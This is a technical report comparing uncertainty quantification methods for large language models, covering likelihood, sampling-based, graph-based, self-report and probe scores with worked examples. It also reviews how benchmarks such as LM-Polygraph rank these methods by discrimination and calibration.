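# Empirical comparisons of uncertainty quantification methods for language models

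## Methods and measures being compared

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. Uncertainty quantification tries to tell right answers from wrong ones without looking up the truth. A method uses the model's output or its internal computations to produce an uncertainty score, which should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the literature as fragmented, with many studies that cannot be compared with one another. The comparative studies that followed run many scores on the same questions. Their results bear on when the score that takes the least computation, based on probabilities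 the model already produces, is good enough, and on which scores keep working on questions unlike those they were tuned on.

In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which the model answers, a method scores the answer, and the system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to pass the answer on or reply "I do not know". A system could also send risky answers to a person for checking. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) sampled several answers to each trivia question from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and scored each question by how much its answers disagreed. Keeping only the half of the questions with the least disagreement raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%, but left the other half unanswered.

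### What a method is allowed to see

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) sorts methods by the access to the model they require. A black-box method uses only the text that a model returns, typically through a company's programming interface. A white-box method also uses token probabilities, hidden states (the vectors of numbers the network computes while producing each token), gradients or the model's parameters.

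The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are used loosely, because some services return token probabilities but nothing else from inside the model. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, call a token-probability score black-box in their abstract but mark it as not black-box in their table of methods. In this report, any method that needs token probabilities is white-box. Access also changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but it did by the time they published.

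The other constraint is compute, which is naturally measured in extra generations, the answers a model must write beyond the one the user receives.

### Scores from the tokens of one answer

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. For an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$ to a question $x$, the sequence probability is the product

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x),$$

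where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. The uncertainty score is $1-P(y\mid x)$, which the literature calls maximum sequence probability, or MSP. Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so long answers look risky merely for being long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y\mid x)\right).$$

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a sequence probability of 0.72 and a perplexity of 1.18. A ten-token answer with 0.9 throughout has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a perplexity of 1.11. The long answer is therefore riskier according to MSP, and the short one is riskier according to perplexity. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length assumes that uncertainty does not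 depend on length. That is sometimes roughly true, but when the task calls for a short exact answer, a long reply may well be a bad sign, and the correction discards that information. The score that Tao and colleagues use, one minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities, ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

Mean token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$ over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, averaged over the positions in the answer. It is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Computing it requires the full distribution at each position, whereas MSP and perplexity require only the probability of each chosen token.

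All three are likelihood baselines, which use the token probabilities of a single answer and require no extra generations. They do better in comparisons than would be expected of such simple methods.

### Scores from several samples

Sampling-based methods treat disagreement among a model's answers to the same question as a sign of uncertainty. They generate several answers, usually at temperature 1 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), and measure how much they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten samples, and Xia and colleagues draw twenty. Both generate the answer under test separately, at a temperature of 0.1, so the samples add to the computation required. Lin and colleagues found that just three samples helped a good deal on one model and dataset.

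Sequence entropy, in its sampled form, is the average surprise of the samples:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y^{(k)}\mid x).$$

Its weakness is that it counts differences in wording as uncertainty. If a model sometimes answers "France's capital is Paris" and sometimes "Paris is France's capital", the measured uncertainty rises even though both answers mean the same thing.

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to remove that effect. It takes three steps. The model first generates the samples. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compares them in pairs, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally the method adds up the probabilities inside each cluster $c$ and takes the entropy over clusters:

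$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x).$$

Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version for black-box models, which replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with the share of samples that fall in cluster $c$. It performed about as well as the original in their tests.

Clustering takes much less compute than sampling. Ten samples need at most 45 pairwise comparisons, each run in both directions, on a model far smaller than the one under test. The clustering model does make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and found it right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure in which some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year, 1998. The procedure put these answers in separate clusters and so measured uncertainty where there was hardly any.

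Hard clusters also discard degrees of closeness, an objection that Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, raise: "apple" ends up as far from "granny smith" as it is from "house". Other scores avoid clusters altogether. Lexical similarity averages the word overlap between all pairs of samples, with low overlap meaning high uncertainty. It requires no second model, but it cannot see paraphrase. The degree-matrix score of Lin and colleagues accepts any similarity measure between 0 and 1. For $m$ samples it adds up each sample's similarity to all $m$ of them, itself included, writes the sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and computes

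$$U_{\text{Deg}}=\frac{\operatorname{trace}(mI-D)}{m^2}=1-\frac{\operatorname{trace}(D)}{m^2}.$$

This is the average distance between two samples.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and five samples read "Canberra", "It is Canberra", "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Sydney".

Counted as strings, there are three distinct answers with shares 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The entropy, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

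$$-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.2\ln 0.2+0.4\ln 0.4)=0.367+0.322+0.367=1.055,$$

the last digit coming from unrounded terms. Counted as meanings, there are two clusters, with three samples for Canberra and two for Sydney:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4)=0.306+0.367=0.673.$$

More than a third of the apparent uncertainty came from the words "It is".

If the degree-matrix score uses a similarity of 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, each Canberra answer matches three samples, counting itself, and each Sydney answer matches two. The diagonal of $D$ is then 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, the trace is 13, and the score is $1-13/25=0.48$. If similarity is instead measured by word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the pair), "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" have a similarity of only one-third. The trace drops to 10.33 and the score rises to 0.59. This sensitivity to the similarity measure fits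 Lin and colleagues' finding on real data that the choice of similarity mattered more than the choice among their formulas.

The three main numbers, 1.055, 0.673 and 0.48, describe the question, so they are the same whether the user receives "Canberra" or "Sydney". Lin and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty, a property of the question, from confidence, a property of one answer. Their degree matrix gives both. Dividing each diagonal entry by $m$ gives a confidence of 0.6 for each Canberra answer and 0.4 for each Sydney answer. Tao and colleagues left sampling methods out of their study partly because semantic entropy describes the question rather than a particular output.

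Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. If all five samples had read "Sydney", every score above would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and does not address mistakes the model has learned and repeats. Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, to which, as of 2023, both 2017 (the season) and 2018 (the date of the game) were fair answers.

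### Distance, self-report and training

Density methods approach the problem from the input side. They treat a question as risky when it looks unlike the data the model has seen. The standard version, Mahalanobis distance, averages the hidden states $h$ of a set of training examples into a centre $\mu$, estimates their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores a new case by

$$(h(x)-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu).$$

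The covariance term gives less weight to directions in which the training examples vary a lot. A relative version subtracts the distance to a broad general corpus, so that the score reflects distance from this task rather than how unusual the text is in general. Neither version needs extra generations or graded answers, but both need hidden states and a sample of training data. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 training examples per dataset for this. The distance can't identify questions that are familiar but hard.

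Two further families get the score from the model's own judgement. For P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with its own proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the "True" option. This requires one short extra pass and access to one token's probability. A black-box model needs several passes, and the share of "True" replies replaces the probability. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five sampled answers for comparison. They also tested prompts that opened with 20 solved examples, and Farquhar and colleagues likewise used up to 20, each marked true or false. P(True) in that form depends on labelled data, so papers that report "P(True)" may have tested rather different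 methods.

Verbalized confidence methods have the model state how sure it is, instead of using its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares a one-stage form, in which the model gives its answer and confidence together, with a two-stage form, which asks for the confidence in a second turn. It also tests having the model propose up to four guesses with a probability for each, and having it pick a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers convert to a number using a survey of 123 people. Tao and colleagues instead use a separate language model to read the answer and rate its hedging words. All of these methods work on black-box models and need at most one extra turn or one call to a judge model.

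Supervised estimators learn from answers already marked right or wrong. Many are probes, which take the model's internal activations as input. Farquhar and colleagues use one of the simplest kinds, a logistic regression on the final hidden state $h$, which estimates the probability of a correct answer as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ with $w$ and $b$ fitted to the labelled examples. The P(IK) estimator of Kadavath and colleagues ("the probability that I know") takes more computation to train. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, graded them, and fine-tuned the entire model with an added output that predicts the share of correct answers from the question alone. Once trained, both estimators need very little computation to run. Their main drawbacks are that they require labelled answers and that the patterns they learn may not carry over to other questions.

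| Method | What it reads | Extra generations per answer | Needs graded answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probability of each generated token | None | No |
| Token entropy | Full distribution at each token | None | No |
| Sequence entropy | Samples and their token probabilities | Often 10–20 | No |
| Semantic entropy | Samples and token probabilities; text alone in the discrete version | Often 10–20, plus pairwise comparisons | No |
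| Lexical similarity, degree matrix | Text of the samples | Often 10–20, plus pairwise comparisons | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states and training data | None | No |
| P(True) | Probability of "True", or repeated replies | One short pass or more | Optional |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | None or one short turn | No |
| Supervised probe | Hidden states | None | Yes |

### Measuring discrimination

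Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The most common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Scores assigned at random give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

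With few answers one can count the pairs by hand. Here are six, sorted from most to least uncertain:

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Correct? | Accuracy of this answer and all below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| B | 0.7 | Yes | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| C | 0.6 | No | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| D | 0.4 | Yes | 3/3 = 1 |
| E | 0.3 | Yes | 2/2 = 1 |
| F | 0.1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |

Six answers are ranked from most to least uncertain. A and C are wrong, and B, D, E and F are right, which makes eight pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A ranks above all four right answers, while C ranks above D, E and F but below B. The wrong answer therefore ranks higher in seven of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

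The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, follows the actual use of the score more closely. It traces the average quality of the remaining answers as the system discards the most uncertain ones first, and it places the area under that curve on a scale from random order to perfect order:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

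The last column of the small table is the curve, and its average is 0.869. With a perfect ranking, A and C would be discarded first and the average would be 0.911. Discarding at random doesn't change the expected accuracy, so the expected average is 0.667. The PRR is therefore $(0.869-0.667)/(0.911-0.667)$, or about 0.83. A negative PRR means the ranking is worse than chance.

Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR because it works with graded quality scores, such as translation ratings, whereas AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong. Both depend on a correctness function, the rule or model that grades the answers, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

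The rescaling matters when figures come from different models. Lin and colleagues and Xia and colleagues report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve without it, and Farquhar and colleagues report a closely related measure. Both measures rise and fall with the model's accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on trivia questions, lexical similarity had an area of 80.3 (out of 100) with LLaMA but only 45.7 with OPT, an older and weaker open model. Rescaled between each model's random and perfect values, the results are 0.74 and 0.69, so most of the gap came from the difference in the models' accuracy.

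### Calibration is a separate property

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves: among answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error, ECE, sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

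A method can have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE. For example, if four answers have confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right, then each right answer has a higher confidence than each wrong one and the AUROC is 1. But all four fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, with mean confidence 0.975 and accuracy 0.5, so the ECE is 0.475. Tian and colleagues note that the reverse also happens. A system that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check.

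ECE also depends on how it is calculated. Splitting the four answers into two bins of two, instead of using bins of equal width, would give an ECE of 0.49. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Tian and colleagues describe squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE values from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A strictly increasing transformation of a score doesn't change how it ranks answers, so a researcher with some graded answers can fit a curve from score to observed accuracy. Vashurin and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never changes direction. Entropies and perplexities need a step like this before ECE can be applied, because they aren't probabilities. However, no increasing curve can fix a bad ranking. A system that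 withholds the riskiest tenth of its answers needs good discrimination, while one that tells a user "90% sure" needs good calibration as well.

### Study designs

The most direct way to compare methods is to run many of them on the same answers from a few models. Vashurin and colleagues tested nearly thirty methods this way on question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking. Xia and colleagues tested twelve on a single 8-billion-parameter model over five datasets. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests 24 black-box methods on four models and four dataset settings. When the model and questions are fixed, a difference in AUROC or PRR comes from the method, but the methods may rank differently on another model. However, Vashurin and colleagues computed perplexity on base models and verbalized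 confidence on instruction-tuned ones, so their results never compare these two scores on the same model.

Surveys of models mainly vary the model rather than the method. Tao and colleagues test 80 models using the same three methods, prompt format and multiple-choice benchmark. This is a good way to look for effects of size or of post-training (the instruction and preference training that follows a model's basic training), especially within one family of models. It gives no information about long answers or sampling-based methods.

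Tests on unfamiliar data keep the model and the estimator but change the questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and then applied it to arithmetic, story completion and code. Farquhar and colleagues compared their probe with semantic entropy, which requires no training, on datasets the probe had not been trained on. Stress tests make narrower changes. Some apply a threshold chosen on one dataset to another, while others keep the question and alter the prompt around it. A regrading study keeps the answers and scores and replaces only the correctness function, so any change in the ranking of methods must come from the grader.

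In trials with closed models, researchers have access only to text and perhaps a few token probabilities. They must sample multiple answers, ask the model for its confidence, or use probabilities from a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one. Combination experiments add one score to another on the same answers. A fair test compares the combination with the better of the two scores alone, with equal compute, because a hybrid that draws ten samples ought to beat a score that draws none. Tests in medicine, law and finance change the subject matter, and if the model or the grader also changes, a drop in AUROC cannot be attributed to the subject alone.

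## Benchmarks that run many methods on the same models

LM-Polygraph is an open-source library that implements many uncertainty scores. Vashurin and colleagues used it to run about thirty of these scores on eleven tasks. Seven use standard datasets: questions about a conversation (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), summarization (XSum), and translation into English from French and from German. In the other four, models write biographies in English, Arabic, Russian or Chinese, and the benchmark measures how well the scores identify false claims.

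On the seven standard datasets, the researchers had full access to two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. For the black-box tests, they used the instruction-tuned versions of both models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and read only the output text. They ran these tests only on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU. Four other open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, generated the biographies.

### Results with open models

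Five methods lead on the four question-answering datasets: claim-conditioned probability (CCP), MSP, HUQ-MD (a hybrid of a likelihood score and Mahalanobis distance), SAR and lexical similarity. The table gives the PRR of these methods and some other familiar scores, averaged over the four datasets. The last two columns give each one's average rank among the 28 scores and variants tested, where lower is better.

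| Method | PRR, Stable LM 2 12B | PRR, Mistral 7B | Mean rank, Stable LM | Mean rank, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 7.38 | 7.50 |
| MSP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 8.88 | 6.38 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 8.62 | 7.88 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 7.88 | 4.88 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.25 | 7.38 |
| Degree matrix | 0.40 | 0.44 | 8.25 | 7.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.43 | 9.25 | 10.62 |
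| Semantic entropy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 14.50 | 12.75 |
| P(True) | 0.03 | −0.03 | 23.00 | 24.50 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 0.04 | 24.38 | 22.25 |

Averaged over both models, the five leaders lie within about 0.01 of one another, which is also the error margin that the researchers give for a single dataset, so their order means very little. They differ much more in what they require. MSP needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model has already written, while SAR and lexical similarity need several extra answers per question, HUQ-MD needs training data, and CCP needs a second model. On average, these additions brought almost no improvement on these datasets. None of the leaders is especially good, since a PRR of 0.48 is less than half of what a perfect ordering would gain.

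The order of the methods also depends on whether their PRRs or their ranks are averaged. On Stable LM, MSP ties for first place by mean PRR but comes sixth by mean rank. It wins MMLU by a clear margin (0.52, against 0.47 for CCP in second place) but ranks lower on the other three datasets, and mean PRR reflects the size of that win while mean rank does not. MSP's lead over the degree-matrix score also comes entirely from MMLU, since both have a PRR of 0.44 when averaged over both models and the other three datasets. The order changes again on summarization and translation, where SAR, the degree-matrix score and semantic entropy lead.

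P(True) does no better than chance here. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the two models are too small to recognize gaps in their own knowledge.

### How claim-conditioned probability works

A token can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to error. The model may have split the probability between two wordings of the same fact, or between two different facts that are both true. CCP is meant to remove both effects and measure only uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

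Suppose a model writes "She was born in Vienna", and its leading candidates for the last word were "Vienna" (probability 0.40), "1890" (0.30), "Austria" (0.20) and "Berlin" (0.10). CCP puts each candidate in the place of the original word. A small language-inference model, of the kind that semantic entropy uses for clustering, then compares each variant with the original claim up to that word. Being born in Vienna implies being born in Austria and contradicts being born in Berlin. It neither implies nor contradicts being born in 1890, which answers a different question, so CCP drops that candidate. The score for the word is the share of the remaining probability that agrees with the claim:

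$$\text{CCP}(y_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\in E}P(y_j^{k}\mid y_{<j},x)}{\sum_{k\in E\cup C}P(y_j^{k}\mid y_{<j},x)}=\frac{0.40+0.20}{0.40+0.20+0.10}=0.86.$$

Here $y_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate at position $j$, $E$ is the set of candidates that the claim implies (including the original word) and $C$ is the set that contradicts it. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of these values over its tokens:

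$$U_{\text{CCP}}=1-\prod_{j}\text{CCP}(y_j).$$

If every other word in the example scores 1, the claim has an uncertainty of 0.14. MSP would use the plain probability of "Vienna", 0.40, and give the claim an uncertainty of at least 0.60. The correction can't help when the model puts nearly all the probability on the wrong city, because CCP and MSP then both give the claim a low uncertainty.

CCP needs no extra generations, but it uses the probabilities of the most likely alternatives at each position and makes many short calls to the inference model. Vashurin and colleagues rate its compute requirements as low, whereas *The Origins of Stochasticity*, which counts calls to an outside model, rates them as medium.

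The method suits the biography test, where the aim is to score single claims inside a longer text. GPT-4 split each biography into claims, matched every claim to the tokens that express it, and judged whether the claim was true. When people checked samples of these judgments, GPT-4 was right on 98% of the English claims and 89% of those in each of the other three languages.

CCP had the highest AUROC of the six scores tested, or tied for it, in every setting. For English biographies by Mistral it reached 0.74, against 0.65 for MSP. In Arabic CCP reached 0.73 and MSP 0.60, and in Russian 0.67 and 0.59. In Chinese CCP tied with P(True) at 0.61, while MSP was close to chance. CCP's extra computation therefore improved results for single claims, though it brought no average gain in question answering. Methods that compare whole samples couldn't be tested, since a second biography of the same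 person may omit the claim.

### How SAR works

SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") modifies sampled sequence entropy in two ways. It gives more weight to the tokens that carry an answer's meaning, and it treats a sampled answer as less uncertain when other samples have similar meanings.

The weights come from deleting one token at a time. A similarity model $g$ compares the question and answer together, with and without the token, and the token's relevance is one minus that similarity. Dividing each relevance by their sum gives weights $w_l$ that add up to 1. The answer's score is then a weighted average of how surprising its tokens were:

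$$\text{TokenSAR}(y)=-\sum_{l} w_l\log P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x).$$

Take the answer "It is Canberra", with token probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. Deleting "It" or "is" hardly changes the meaning, so let those two tokens have weights of 0.05 each and "Canberra" a weight of 0.90. TokenSAR is then

$$-(0.05\ln 0.3+0.05\ln 0.9+0.90\ln 0.8)=0.266.$$

Converting this back into a probability-like number gives $P'=e^{-0.266}=0.77$. The plain sequence probability is 0.22, and the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which weights them equally, is 0.60. The model's uncertainty about whether to begin with "It" barely affects the score.

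The second change works on a set of $K$ samples. Each sample keeps its own $P'$ and adds the $P'$ of every other sample in proportion to their similarity:

$$U_{\text{SAR}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Bigl(P'(y^{(k)})+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\neq k}g(y^{(k)},y^{(j)})\,P'(y^{(j)})\Bigr).$$

The constant $t$ sets how much support a sample gets from the others. Suppose the other two samples are "Canberra", with a $P'$ of 0.40, and "Sydney", with 0.20. Let the similarity be 1 between the two Canberra answers and 0 between either of them and Sydney, and let $t$ be 1. Each Canberra answer then counts as 0.77 + 0.40 = 1.17, while Sydney stays at 0.20. The uncertainty is 0.43, compared with 0.93 without the support between samples. A value like 1.17 can't be a probability, and SAR can be negative when all the samples agree, but neither matters for ranking.

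SAR uses degrees of similarity where semantic entropy uses hard clusters, and it had the higher average PRR on both models.

Vashurin and colleagues also tested the two halves of SAR separately. TokenSAR, which needs no samples, had a PRR of 0.40 on Stable LM and 0.42 on Mistral, no better than perplexity. The other half, which only adds support between samples, had 0.38 on Stable LM and 0.42 on Mistral. Combining the two raised the PRR to 0.48 on Mistral, which justified the extra computation there. On Stable LM, the full method reached 0.41, the same as perplexity.

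### Results from text alone

Among methods that don't use token probabilities, three graph-based scores perform best. They treat the samples as points in a network and link more similar samples more strongly. One of them, the degree-matrix score, measures the average distance between samples.

The eigenvalue score is a softened count of distinct meanings. If $S$ is the matrix of similarities between the samples and $D$ holds its row sums on the diagonal, the method computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the normalized graph Laplacian and adds up how far each falls below 1:

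$$L=I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2},\qquad U_{\text{EigV}}=\sum_k\max(0,1-\lambda_k).$$

The five answers about Australia's capital in the earlier example give a result of 2, one for Canberra and one for Sydney, when similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise. With word overlap as the similarity, the result rises to 2.46 because "It is Canberra" counts as partly different from "Canberra". Eccentricity, the third graph-based score, uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix to give each sample a position in space, then measures how far the samples lie from their centre.

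Averaged over the three datasets, the eigenvalue score had a PRR of 0.42 on GPT-4o-mini, 0.38 on the chat version of Stable LM and 0.36 on the instruction-tuned Mistral. These figures use a language-inference model to measure similarity; using word overlap instead cut the PRR on Stable LM to 0.29. The best verbalized-confidence prompt for each model reached 0.40, 0.25 and 0.31, in the same order. Asking the model how sure it was therefore worked nearly as well as comparing its samples on GPT-4o-mini, but much worse on Stable LM.

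These last comparisons are harder to interpret because a prompt that asks for confidence can change the answer. Stable LM's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 43% to 56% depending on which confidence prompt the researchers used, so different verbalized methods were ranking different sets of answers. PRR adjusts for overall accuracy, but not for differences in how hard the mistakes are to spot.

Vashurin and colleagues also compared ways of turning a raw score into a confidence between 0 and 1. For almost all methods, fitting the score to the observed quality of answers gave better calibration than simply rescaling it. One way to fit it is to group answers into bins of similar uncertainty and report the average quality in each bin, but this can change the ranking of the answers. With binning, the PRR of a score that counts the distinct meanings among the samples fell by 0.375. The PRR of P(True)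 rose by 0.784, presumably because its raw ranking was backwards and binning reversed it. Fitting with isotonic regression preserves the ranking, and it left the PRR of nearly every method unchanged.

### A second benchmark with smaller models

*The Origins of Stochasticity*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers at Nanjing University, tests 21 methods on five models. Four are small open models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. The fifth, DeepSeek-V3, is far larger. The researchers accessed it through its API and could run only seven black-box methods on it. The datasets are TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems whose solutions are checked with unit tests.

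The researchers tested sixteen of the methods on models that answered immediately. They then prompted the four small models to reason step by step before answering, and added five scores designed for that setting. They evaluated everything with seven metrics: three for ranking (AUROC and two other areas under curves), three for calibration (including ECE), and one that measures error as the system answers more questions. The overall ranking averages all seven metrics over the four small models.

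The degree-matrix and eigenvalue scores rank highest both when models answer directly and when they reason first. With direct answers, MSP comes next and is the best of the single-pass methods, which don't compare several samples. With reasoning, MSP falls ten places, while semantic entropy rises six. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes outputs vary more in length and style, which adds noise to token probabilities but gives methods that compare samples more information to use. The scores designed for reasoning rank at the bottom.

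The two benchmarks share fewer methods than their long lists suggest. Of the five leading methods in LM-Polygraph's open-model test, *The Origins of Stochasticity* includes only MSP, leaving out CCP, SAR, HUQ-MD and lexical similarity. The degree-matrix score ranked first in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, but against a different set of methods, so this doesn't contradict LM-Polygraph's result.

The two winners are also nearly the same method. Both summarize the same similarity matrix, and their AUROCs on TriviaQA differ by at most 0.0007 on each of the five models. Such duplication affects mean ranks, because each added near-copy of a strong method lowers the rank of every weaker method by one place, even though their scores stay the same.

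### The order depends on the model

The overall ranking hides a reversal between models. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA, multiplied by 100, when the models answer directly.

| Model | MSP | Degree matrix | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.7 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.8 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.7 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 48.7 |

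MSP beats the degree-matrix score by nine points on Qwen3-4B, but loses to it by almost twenty on Llama-3.2-1B and by twenty-four on Llama-3.2-3B. The error margins are mostly below one point, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, because MSP scores much better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, but slightly worse on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one.

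Averaged over the four models, the degree-matrix score leads by about nine points, but no single model has a gap close to that. The average is a poor guide for Qwen3-4B, where the degree-matrix score needs extra samples and ranks trivia answers worse than token probabilities do.

The performance of P(True) varies even more across models. It is the best of all sixteen methods on Qwen3-4B but slightly worse than guessing on Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers attribute such differences to the Qwen models' greater ability to judge their own output. These results suggest that a poor result for P(True) on one small model does little to predict its performance on another.

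The overall ranking leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the one large model tested. The degree-matrix score, which ranked first on the four small models, was weak at detecting DeepSeek-V3's errors. Its AUROC was only 57.3 on TriviaQA, where none of the seven methods exceeded 58.2, and 41.5 on HumanEval, below the 50 of random guessing. On GSM8K it reached 68.5, compared with 81.0 for BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own judgment. A large model may give the same trivia answer every time whether it is right or wrong, which would leave these scores little disagreement to measure.

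### Problems with the averages

Some comparisons in the overall ranking in *The Origins of Stochasticity* provide very little information. The small Qwen models get only a few percent of GSM8K questions right when they answer without reasoning, so the comparison depends on few correct answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, MSP has an AUROC of 47.3 with a margin of 5.0, and the degree-matrix score has 45.7 with a margin of 4.0. Margins are similar on HumanEval because the dataset is small. In a mean rank, a chance difference on these datasets can count as much as a twenty-point gap on TriviaQA.

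Two of the seven metrics also measure nearly the same thing. One is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and the other is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which tracks the error rate of the remaining answers instead of their accuracy. In the published tables, the two add up to almost exactly 100 for every method, so the ranking counts the same result twice.

The methods also don't all seem to have ranked the same answers. When Qwen3-4B answers GSM8K questions directly, scores with an AUROC near 50 have accuracy-rejection areas of about 4, which implies that the model gets about 4% of the questions right. At that accuracy $p$, even a perfect ordering would give an area of only

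$$p(1-\ln p)=0.04\,(1-\ln 0.04)\approx 0.17,$$

or 17 on the scale of the tables. Verbalized confidence has an area of 31.0 and P(True) has 38.4. These two methods must have been ranking answers with a much higher accuracy, perhaps because their prompts were different. Their places in the overall ranking then partly reflect better answers rather than better uncertainty scores. The TriviaQA comparison between MSP and the degree matrix doesn't depend on these two methods, and AUROC doesn't rise merely because a model gets more answers right.

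This removes some of the design's main advantage. In the open-model half of LM-Polygraph, every score ranks the same answers, but that no longer holds when a method uses its own prompt for answering.

The benchmarks have other limits even when the answers are identical. Both ran white-box scores only on models with at most 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini appear only in black-box tests, so neither benchmark compares MSP with agreement between samples on a large model. The question datasets are also public and several years old (TriviaQA dates from 2017, MMLU and GSM8K from 2021), so models may have seen some of the answers in training. This could make correct answers unusually probable and make the likelihood baselines look better than they are. The benchmarks are most useful for ruling methods out, since a method that needs a lot of computation is hard to justify if it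 can't beat MSP under such controlled conditions. They are much weaker grounds for choosing a method for an untested model.

### Reusing saved outputs

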